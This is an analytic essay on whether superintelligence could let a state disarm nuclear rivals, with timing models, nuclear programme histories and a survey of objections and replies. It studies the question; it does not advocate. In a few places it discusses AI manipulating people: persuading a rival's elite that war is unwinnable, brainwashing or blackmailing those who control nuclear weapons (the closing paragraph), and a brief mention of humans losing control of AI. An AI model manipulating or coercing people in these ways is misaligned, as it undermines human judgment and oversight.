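Countermeasures have to be in place before an attack, and critics of the AI strategists concede more on timing than on any other point. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI progress produces a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, he expects dangerous periods in which a state's deterrent is vulnerable. He added that this could happen even without a fast takeoff if the threatened state is slow to adapt for bureaucratic or political reasons.

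Fearon concedes less, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that his arguments don't depend critically on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives. But the arrival date matters less here than how quickly a lead in AI becomes a usable weapon. Whether superintelligence is built in 2028 or 2045, its military uses could develop faster than a rival could adapt its defences. Fearon says little about that speed. He accepts, when discussing conventional missiles, that having time to build and adjust would help the defender. He also expects a lag between almost any AI-generated idea and its military use, because engineering, production and exercises have to come first.

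### When a window opens

Whether a rival can adapt in time depends on three periods. The leader needs F months to turn a breakthrough into a usable force. The rival needs N months to notice and then R months to repair its deterrent. If both sides' times are counted from the breakthrough and N + R is greater than F, the rival is vulnerable for N + R − F months, from when the leader's force is ready until the deterrent is repaired.

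Two cases with made-up but plausible figures show how different the results can be. In one, the leader builds a missile defence in orbit and the rival builds more missiles in response. In the other, the leader writes software to track mobile launchers in satellite images it already collects, and the rival responds by sending out decoys and changing how its launchers move.

| | Missile defence in orbit | Software that follows launchers |
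|---|---|---|
| Leader's time to a usable force (F) | 48 months | 4 months |
| Rival's time to notice (N) | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rival's time to repair (R) | 30 months | 3 months |
| Result | Rival is ready 12 months early | Window of 11 months |

The rival in the second case has a quick, cheap remedy but doesn't know it needs one. If it had suspected the software from the start, it would have finished after three months, one month before the leader was ready.

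A rival with several kinds of nuclear force is better protected because the leader has to threaten all of them at once. The window opens only when the leader finishes its slowest project, and it closes as soon as the rival makes any one force safe again. If the same leader needs 36 months to build a system that finds submarines, the rival's launchers will have been safe again for 21 months by then, and no window opens.

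This protection weakens if AI speeds up everything the leader does. If all its projects go ten times faster, the submarine system takes 3.6 months instead of 36. The rival still needs 15 months to notice and counter the threat to its launchers, so it is exposed for more than 11 months. This is probably AI strategists' best argument for treating a fast takeoff as a special case, because it doesn't require any single invention to be decisive.

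But some of the leader's work may not speed up. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change to take much longer than a technological breakthrough, even if the breakthrough happens overnight. Suppose manufacturing, sea trials and training take 24 of the 36 months, and AI can't accelerate them. Doing the other 12 months of work ten times faster would only cut the total to about 25 months, and the window would disappear again. The AI strategists' argument therefore requires AI to accelerate the slow practical work as well as the research.

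### Gains that a rival may never see

Winter-Levy argues that rivals could see a physical military build-up by the leader, such as filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to respond. They may not notice if the leader instead uses AI to get more out of signals and images it already collects.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more optimistic that rivals would notice breakthroughs towards AGI. They expect these to be fairly visible because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their work. They also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and any temporary lead to be too uncertain to tempt the leading power into dramatic action.

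Both views could be right, since a government can read about a new model without learning what a foreign intelligence agency does with it. A cautious rival could count its time to respond from the model's release, assuming that foreign analysts already have it. This would work much less well if the leader kept its best models secret. Vaynman and Volpe themselves warn that states could use visible commercial work to hide military applications.

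A hidden advantage is also hard to use for anything short of war. Superintelligence strategists often hope that the leading state could coerce its rivals without attacking them, but Beijing can't give in to a threat it doesn't know about. If Washington revealed that it could track every Chinese launcher, China would start looking for a countermeasure. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead states into war, notes that a state may be unable to use a technological advantage on a small scale without letting its adversaries learn and respond. A hidden advantage would therefore be most useful to a government prepared to launch a disarming strike.

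### How long governments take

Governments have taken from days to more than a decade to protect or renew their nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force spread its medium-range bombers across dozens of airfields within days. New weapons take much longer, even when governments rush them. The US Navy got approval for Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, at the end of 1956 and sent the first submarine armed with it on patrol in November 1960.

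| Measure | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Dispersing American bombers, 1962 | Days |
| Building China's three new silo fields, from about 2020 to 2022 | Under three years |
| Polaris, from approval to first patrol, 1956 to 1960 | About four years |
| Sentinel, from main contract to first missiles in service, from 2020 | Nine years planned, several more expected |

China's new missile fields contain at least 300 silos, so a rich state can give an attacker hundreds of extra targets in under three years. Filling the silos took longer, and at the end of 2025 the Pentagon thought China had put missiles in more than 100 of them. An empty silo still protects the loaded ones if the attacker can't tell it is empty and has to use a warhead on it.

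The silo fields also suggest how long a buildup can escape public notice. Independent researchers found the first field, with over 100 silos under construction in open desert, in commercial satellite images in June 2021, more than a year after work there seems to have begun. American intelligence agencies may have known much sooner.

Delays to Sentinel, the missile meant to replace those in America's existing silos, are better evidence of how long the United States takes without urgent pressure than of how fast it would move in an emergency. The old missiles still work, so a late replacement doesn't leave the country exposed. If the government learned of an unexpected threat, it would have to rely at first on equipment it already owned and procedures its crews had practised.

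By published measures, AI has been advancing much faster than any of these programmes except the dispersal of bombers. If the length of cyber task AI could complete kept doubling at the AI Security Institute's February 2026 rate, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years China might need to build more silos. It would grow eight million-fold over the nine years originally planned for Sentinel, and a figure that large is a good reason not to project the trend very far.

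That trend and GPT-6 Astra's cyber results concern software, where a leader's advantage is likely to arrive fastest and be hardest to see. They don't measure how long armed forces would need to integrate such a model into a disarming strike. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that militaries would need more than a few years after its arrival to integrate it widely. If he is right, China would have time to build another round of silos after AGI arrives and before militaries use it widely.

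### What a deterrent buys

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear deterrent will mainly buy its owner time. It attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to deterrence theory and luck, but most of all to the slow pace of progress. Each component of the intercontinental missile came into service too slowly, and mattered too little on its own, for any state to overturn deterrence suddenly. The essay expects this to change once AI automates military research, because the leader could jump years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals.

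Uncertainty about a first strike would still give a rival time to strengthen its deterrent. The stronger deterrent would give it more time, and the cycle would repeat until the pace of new technology slowed. The essay argues that China could probably keep this up because it has its own AI industry, which could help it automate factories and develop new weapons while the leader was still building defences. Even the Trump administration's three-year estimate for Golden Dome, which the essay treats as optimistic, would give China long enough to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

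This cycle works only if China can finish each repair before the next threat appears. Suppose the leader finds a new way to threaten China's forces every 24 months, and China takes 11 months to counter each one. China would then be vulnerable 46 per cent of the time. If a new threat appeared every ten months, China would always be vulnerable. The essay's confidence about China therefore depends on China's AI speeding up repairs as much as the leader's AI speeds up new threats. That seems reasonable if China is a few months behind, but much less certain if it is several years behind.

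The essay is more pessimistic about Russia, which it says has "approximately zero ability to compete in AI". In its scenario, the United States and China grow so fast that Russia loses all its economic influence and eventually collapses politically, as the Soviet Union did, so a disarming strike would probably be unnecessary. The essay argues that the smaller nuclear states are even easier to overpower, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

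The Soviet collapse gives the essay less support than it needs. The Soviet Union broke up without a military defeat, but Russia kept the nuclear weapons and no foreign government took control of the country. Economic decline can bring down a nuclear state's government, but a rival can't necessarily choose what replaces it. The essay also mentions that Russia might have a way out if another country, such as China, supplied it with computing power and advanced models. China would have good reason to do so if it feared being the next target.

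The essay also describes a slower strategy, in which the leader never gives its rival a clear moment to resist. The leader could build up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan, use propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war there was unwinnable, and make small, deniable attacks on the rival's industry and research. This strategy aims to lengthen the time the rival takes to notice.

The essay acknowledges two weaknesses in this approach. First, nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke nuclear escalation, because that depends on domestic politics, leaders' fears for their regime and even their personal honour. Second, the rival's leaders could use their own AI to check the arguments they heard. The essay tentatively predicts that this would stop another AI from manipulating them at will, because they would trust their own AI and it would have the advantage of arguing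 for the truth. A state without good AI of its own would lack this protection too.

### Fear of a window

A government may attack because it believes a window is about to open, even if it is wrong. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues he is mainly concerned with preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Such an attack might target a data centre, a chip factory or the people who build the models, using anything from a missile strike to covert sabotage. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a government that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

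*AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains why waiting for proof might seem too dangerous. If a new technology is going to eliminate a state's second strike, that state has a reason to act before the technology is ready. The leading state could promise not to use it, but nobody could punish it for breaking the promise once retaliation had become impossible. A state that wrongly fears losing its second strike has the same reason to act early. A government that reacts to every rumour can notice a real threat sooner, but it will also react more often to threats that don't exist.

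Mueller doesn't think this makes war likely. He observes that leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large, and that wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. He worries more about limited or covert attacks, which can look safe and then escalate. Like Lalwani, he advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has little influence over this compared with companies and individuals who attract investment by making big claims.

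This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's "no contest" claim even if he is right, because China's leaders can read it too. But governments also need to prepare for a fast takeoff. Lalwani recommends taking the possibility seriously even if it is improbable, and hiring people who understand both AI and nuclear policy. That is compatible with Mueller's advice as long as governments prepare without advertising a coming superweapon.

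Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down. They want the United States to prepare for several possible futures, make its AI industry more resilient, and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Doing some of the repair work before a breakthrough would shorten the time needed afterwards, but a rival might see some of the new defences as preparation for a first strike.

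Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make false fears more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues the main danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments are guessing at one another's capabilities, so a quicker and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks competitive speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. A faster race would shorten the period of guessing but also leave rivals less time to adapt. Kreps's argument therefore depends on transparency as well as speed, but governments that fear a disarming strike have strong reasons for secrecy.

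### What frightened states do with AI

Fear of being disarmed can also change how a government runs its own nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes may let an algorithm judge whether an attack is under way, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers, or authorise crews in advance to fire. These measures might protect its ability to retaliate, but they could also start a nuclear war by mistake.

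In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and didn't report an attack. Horowitz fears that a future officer might trust the machine, or that there might be no officer at all. An algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there have been so few real attacks.

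He expects the risk to change over time. At first, people tend to trust a new technology too much. After some disappointments they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations move closer to what it can do. He suggests that rapid AI progress could shorten the dangerous early stage by making systems reliable sooner. It could also prolong that stage if new systems arrived before operators had learned the weaknesses of the old ones.

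Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to test his argument. He thinks it might explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions, and he suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Russia fits the argument less well, because it has a large and varied arsenal but has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. He attributes this to Russia's perceived inferiority in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. So confidence in a second strike can't be the only thing that affects a state's interest in automation.

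His article is also a limited guide to superintelligence because it covers algorithms built for specific tasks, leaves out AGI, and illustrates the disagreement about future progress with a 2017 survey of AI researchers. He doubts that AI surveillance will make mobile launchers and submarines easy to destroy, but he accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

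To reduce the risk of accidents, Horowitz suggests that countries agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. The United States and China made a similar statement in November 2024. Horowitz warns that states less confident in their second-strike capability may be less willing to join such an agreement, particularly if they fear an attack that would kill their leaders before anyone could respond.

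## Which objections did AI strategists concede, answer or ignore?

Nuclear specialists and AI strategists have rarely replied to each other directly, but their later texts show what each side adopted from the other. An objection counts as conceded if an AI strategist narrows the claim it challenges, answered if they give a reason against it, and only noted if they mention it but do neither. It counts as ignored if they later write about the same point without mentioning it.

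An AI strategist's silence on an objection is weak evidence of what they think of it, because they may have been short of space or interested in something else. Strategists who wrote before Fearon's chapter came out in September 2025 can't be said to have ignored it, although Geist, MacDonald, and Glaser and Fetter had already published related arguments. AI strategists also disagree among themselves, so a concession by one doesn't commit the others.

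### Early doubts on the AI side

Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of possible superweapons in March 2025, about two years after Geist's book came out. The list includes a "fog of war machine", Geist's idea for deceiving an enemy's sensors to protect a state's own forces. Hendrycks and his colleagues present the machine only as a threat that could sow confusion and mask a state's intentions. In their passage on superweapons, they ignore the possibility that it could also hide a rival's launchers.

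Later that month, philosopher Simon Goldstein, who once worked at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, and law professor Peter Salib raised several of the objections that Fearon would publish in September. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) pointed out that nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards, and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. The American weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though Goldstein and Salib thought hackers had a better chance against the systems that transmit launch orders. Physics also limits how far a submarine's engine noise travels through churning water.

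They concluded that Aschenbrenner could be right but that it was "far from obvious", which is a concession because he had called success likely. They also warned that people writing about AI most often underrate how much it could change, but can also make the mistake of assuming that it will be able to do anything, however difficult.

Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter respond to destruction, so an attacker might cut communications without triggering either. Goldstein and Salib suggest a system that would partly solve this problem by launching automatically unless its owner cancels the launch at regular intervals with a cryptographic signal. An attacker who cut the link would then cause the retaliation it was trying to prevent, but so would an ordinary breakdown. If the owner had to cancel once a day and the signal failed by accident once in 10,000 days, the chance of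 an accidental launch within ten years would be about 31 per cent (1 − 0.9999^3650). Goldstein and Salib themselves call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

They also suggest that a weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it there. Missile defence could not stop these weapons because they would not be launched. But most research on nuclear winter concerns soot from burning cities, and explosions far from any city would probably produce much less soot. The stockpile would also have to stay hidden from the attacker's AI.

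Goldstein and Salib accepted that AGI could bring large military gains without disarming anyone. A state that led in AGI might win proxy wars easily, because its rivals wouldn't risk nuclear war over another country's territory. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would call the winner's position subnuclear dominance.

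In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used the disarming claim as an argument against racing. They wrote that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find, letting a state strike with a much lower risk of retaliation. Their passage on nuclear instability doesn't discuss how the other side might hide its weapons better, but it cites Geist and Andrew Lohn's 2018 work for the point that a mere impression of vulnerability could undermine deterrence.

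Later in the same paper, however, they doubt that any single step in AI capability would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They suggest that the leader might need to be at level 30, say, while its competitors were at level 15. They also cite Ding and Dafoe's doubts that AI can quickly be turned into military dominance. In doing so, they concede much of the argument that inventions take time to become military forces.

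Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals could steal the leader's AI, an objection the nuclear specialists have largely left to others. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would keep out the best-equipped governments. A rival that stole the model would fall much less far behind if it had enough chips to run it, but it would still have to turn the model's ideas into defences before the leader turned them into weapons.

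### A defence of sabotage

By September 2025, several analysts had criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restated the nuclear claim, writing that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". A few lines later they said that such a state "would likely have the power to completely dominate its rivals", without explaining the change from "might" to "would likely".

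Hendrycks and Khoja's examples of superweapons are missile defence, next-generation drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. They leave out transparent oceans and the tracking of mobile launchers, which were both on the March list. The omission is probably a result of summarising a long paper in a short essay, though it could be a quiet retreat. They say that the speed at which the leader could develop and field new weapons matters more than any specific weapon. They assert that the leader could field weapons quickly but don't discuss factories, training or military bureaucracy, even though Horowitz had applied his theory of military adoption to AI seven years earlier.

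Most of the essay deals with other objections. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a state whose AI carried out all of its AI research could leap ahead. That is a reason to expect a large lead in AI, but it doesn't show whether the lead would threaten a rival's submarines. David Abecassis had argued that such a leap might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the project.

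The same months or years would also give a rival time to protect its nuclear weapons. It could disperse its launchers within days and build hundreds of silos in under three years. Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider this less provocative alternative to attacking a data centre. They could argue that superintelligence would defeat each new protection as it appeared, but they would have to make that case. In their essay, they ignore the objections about hidden weapons and countermeasures, including those that Goldstein and Salib had raised six months earlier. They don't mention Fearon's chapter either, but it came out the same month, so they may not have seen it.

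Nuclear deterrence is a problem for sabotage too, because a government too afraid of retaliation to attack its rival's missiles may also be afraid to bomb its rival's data centres. Delaney discusses this in a later IAPS article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which sets out the reasons for and against each step of the sabotage argument.

Delaney's argument depends on three conditions, and he estimates the probability of each. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent), it must respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent), and the United States must back down (about 60 per cent). The probability of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

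His only listed reason against the first step is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. He writes that a state can isolate its command systems from hackers, and that an attempt to disable every weapon would probably miss some. In his example, tiny drones set off small explosions to jam missile launch mechanisms temporarily, but he thinks potentially dozens of warheads would still be usable. If China has 600 warheads and between 24 and 60 remain usable, the attack has disabled 90 to 96 per cent of them, so his example assumes a quite successful attack.

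Delaney says he doesn't endorse every reason he lists. But he gives counterpoints to most of the others and none to this one, so he leaves the objection unanswered. The nuclear objection also matters a lot to his total, which would fall to about 13 per cent if China's leaders became confident in their deterrent and the first probability fell by half, to 35 per cent.

Elsewhere Delaney makes a concession by distinguishing a decisive advantage, which leaves the leader almost certain to achieve its aims, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. If part of China's arsenal survived, the United States might have a decisive advantage but would still be risking its own cities. Aschenbrenner's promise of victory "without taking significant casualties" requires an overwhelming advantage. The distinction is useful, but Delaney applies it inconsistently, because he also treats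 surviving warheads as a reason to doubt that the United States would have a decisive advantage.

### A race with no second strike

In December 2025, the finance scholar David Tan published *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which presents a mathematical model that assumes no retaliation. Tan asks why states would race to build AGI if it might destroy them. He argues that the loser would suffer the same catastrophe as the winner, so holding back offers no protection.

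In his model, AGI is worth V and costs I to build. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The loser gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

A state is indifferent between leading and following when the payoffs are equal. The term containing D, the size of the catastrophe, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the state races once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). A bigger catastrophe therefore doesn't discourage any state from racing.

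Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives. Striking first is then worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike succeeds, so a bigger catastrophe does discourage an attack. In the AGI race, he writes, "there is no credible threat of a second strike".

He gets this result by assuming that S is close to zero, because AGI would let the winner dominate the loser in every domain. He cites Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence to support this assumption. But the nuclear specialists dispute that AGI would let the winner dominate a nuclear power, so the model can't be evidence against them.

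It is easy to put retaliation back in. Suppose that I is 1, π is 0.9 and S is zero, and that a leader that builds safe AGI and tries to dominate its rival has a 50 per cent chance of suffering nuclear retaliation. If the leader alone bears that cost, the prize has to be worth at least this much:

| Damage | Tan's AGI race | Tan's nuclear standoff | AGI race with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 12 | 51 |
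| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112 | 501 |

In the last column, the damage is what retaliation would do to the leader, and the size of the disaster matters again. The leader could avoid retaliation by not trying to dominate its rival, but the rival would then keep part of the value, so S would no longer be zero and racing would again be less attractive. If a nuclear exchange hurt both sides equally, its harm would cancel out, just as the harm from an AI catastrophe does. Tan's central result about misaligned AI therefore holds under his assumptions, but his contrast with nuclear deterrence depends on who would suffer from retaliation.

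One of the remedies he recommends is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the state or company that deploys unsafe AGI. A surviving nuclear force would impose a similar one-sided penalty on a leader that tried to conquer its rival.

Tan's May 2026 draft thanks Alvin Moon, who wrote with Geist about the limits of superintelligent computers, and Joel Predd, who helped edit the collection that contains Fearon's chapter. Both works were already in print, yet the draft's account of the loser's payoff ignores the objection, because it doesn't discuss whether the loser's nuclear weapons would survive.

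### Fearon in a few sentences

In October 2026, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the subject with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They summarize Fearon's main argument in one sentence, saying that he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In a footnote, they add that AGI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. This goes further than the 2025 paper's passage on nuclear instability, but they only note the objection.

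Rendall and colleagues then argue that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. That is a good reason to avoid a race, but it doesn't answer Fearon, who also thinks the greater danger lies in a crisis where each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues introduce him as one of the less worried analysts, which is fair about disarming strikes but misleading about crises.

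They do answer Fearon's question about how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They take the question as a way of dismissing the threat, and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

This is only a partial answer. It shows that superintelligence might do things nobody can foresee, but Fearon already allows for that when he calls a disarming strike "not likely". He complained about "AGI Calvinball" because people who assume a superintelligence has unlimited powers can't plan against it. Rendall and his co-authors are also mostly defending a different claim here, that humans might lose control of AI. If that happened, it would matter much less which government had the better nuclear deterrent.

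They come close to playing Calvinball themselves, making up the rules as they go, when they write that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. If so, people can't judge whether a nuclear state's defences would fail or hold, which undermines Aschenbrenner's view that disarmament "seems likely" as much as Fearon's that it is "not likely".

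They side with the critics on Aschenbrenner. As they read it, his plan requires the United States either to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or to disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They say this "could be a tall order". Elsewhere they cite Fearon's point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. They don't develop either point, but they clearly don't assume the United States would win easily.

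### Did Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks change their minds?

Rendall and colleagues still cited Aschenbrenner's June 2024 chapter for his view more than two years after he published it. Tan also relies on his 2024 text, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. None of them mentions a later revision or defence where they discuss his argument, though he may have offered one elsewhere, such as in an interview.

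Hendrycks replied at least once, in a September 2025 essay with Khoja that repeats the claim. When Khoja shared a repost of the essay, he wrote that it perhaps argued for the importance of AI deterrence better than the original paper had. Hendrycks's AI Frontiers author page lists two more recent essays, one on infrastructure for AI agents and one on utilitarians at AI companies. Neither title suggests that he returned to nuclear weapons.

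Hendrycks also edits AI Frontiers, which published Pimpale's June 2026 argument that a large lead in AI could endanger nuclear deterrence. The article provides the kind of engineering detail that *Superintelligence Strategy* lacks, though publishing it doesn't imply endorsement.

### The record by objection

Several AI-side texts bear on some of these objections. The table gives one example for each.

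| Objection | Raised by | AI-side text | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can help a state hide its weapons | Geist | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ignored | The list of superweapons treats AI deception only as a threat |
| Countermeasures can protect mobile launchers | MacDonald, Lalwani | Pimpale | Answered | He would destroy launchers in their garrisons before they disperse |
| A state can isolate its command systems | Fearon | IAPS | Noted | Delaney lists the point and offers no counterpoint |
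| Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike | Fearon, Winter-Levy | *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Conceded | The essay considers a strike too uncertain to justify the risk |
| Missile defence would let too many warheads through | Fearon, Winter-Levy | Pimpale | Answered | He relies on cheap interceptors to stop what a first strike misses |
| A state can deliver bombs without missiles | Fearon | Rendall and colleagues | Ignored | Their sentence on Fearon mentions countermeasures only in general |
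| People can't plan against unlimited assumptions about AI | Fearon | Rendall and colleagues | Answered in part | They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable |
| Inventions take time to become military power | Horowitz, Fearon | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Conceded | They think dominance may require a very large lead |
| A few surviving weapons can do terrible damage | Bundy, Winter-Levy | IAPS | Conceded | Delaney separates winning from winning at negligible cost |
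| A second strike protects the loser of the AI race | Goldstein and Salib | Tan | Ignored | The model assumes that the loser keeps almost nothing |

Pimpale gives the only detailed answers on weapons and engineering, and he published them two years after Aschenbrenner made the claim. The concessions come from authors who had not promised an easy victory, so they gave up little by conceding. Their concessions still matter because they show that people can take superintelligence seriously without believing that it would quickly disarm China or Russia.

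### What the nuclear specialists left unanswered

The specialists' arguments have gaps too, and the largest is in how they treat fast takeoff. Winter-Levy and Lalwani admit that it could change their conclusions, but Fearon says little about the speed of progress, and Stefanick's forecast for submarines doesn't cover a leader that suddenly gets decades ahead.

Horowitz expressly leaves AGI out of his 2026 article. He writes that people keep redefining AI as whatever computers can't yet do. Chess and Go programs seemed intelligent until they won, and then people saw them as ordinary software. This shifting definition is a sensible reason to study specific uses of AI, which is all he claims to do. But the article gives no reason to expect that AGI will arrive slowly, so readers can't use its conclusions to rule out a sudden loss of deterrence.

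The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains both sides of this disagreement. In his chapter, Miles Brundage argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent a long time developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction, talking to each other and building trust. He writes that AI could transform the strategic situation "within weeks or months", and concludes that the usual reasons for thinking preemptive war unlikely are weaker for AI. Fearon's countermeasures don't answer this argument, because many of them would take longer than weeks or months to put in place.

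Some critics have responded more to the AI strategists' tone than to their timetable. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) opens by describing "a great deal of hype" about military AI and cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example. The charge may be fair, but hype about a technology doesn't show how fast it will develop. Her opening also concerns their prediction that the prospect of superintelligence could tempt states into preventive strikes, which could happen even if superintelligence never disarmed anyone.

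The specialists have also said little about an attacker with automated factories. When Stefanick called a network of 100,000 underwater drones impractical, he was judging what an ordinary navy could build. To answer Aschenbrenner, a critic would have to show either that robots won't multiply industrial output or that a rival would still have time to respond. Fearon tries to show the first by listing the political and organisational obstacles to rebuilding an arms industry, but he doesn't estimate how much delay they would cause.

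Fearon himself points out another gap by making an exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite a June 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Winning an argument is much easier than turning a missile crew against its own government. An AI would have difficulty talking to a crew that receives only coded orders, but leaders and technicians would be easier to reach.
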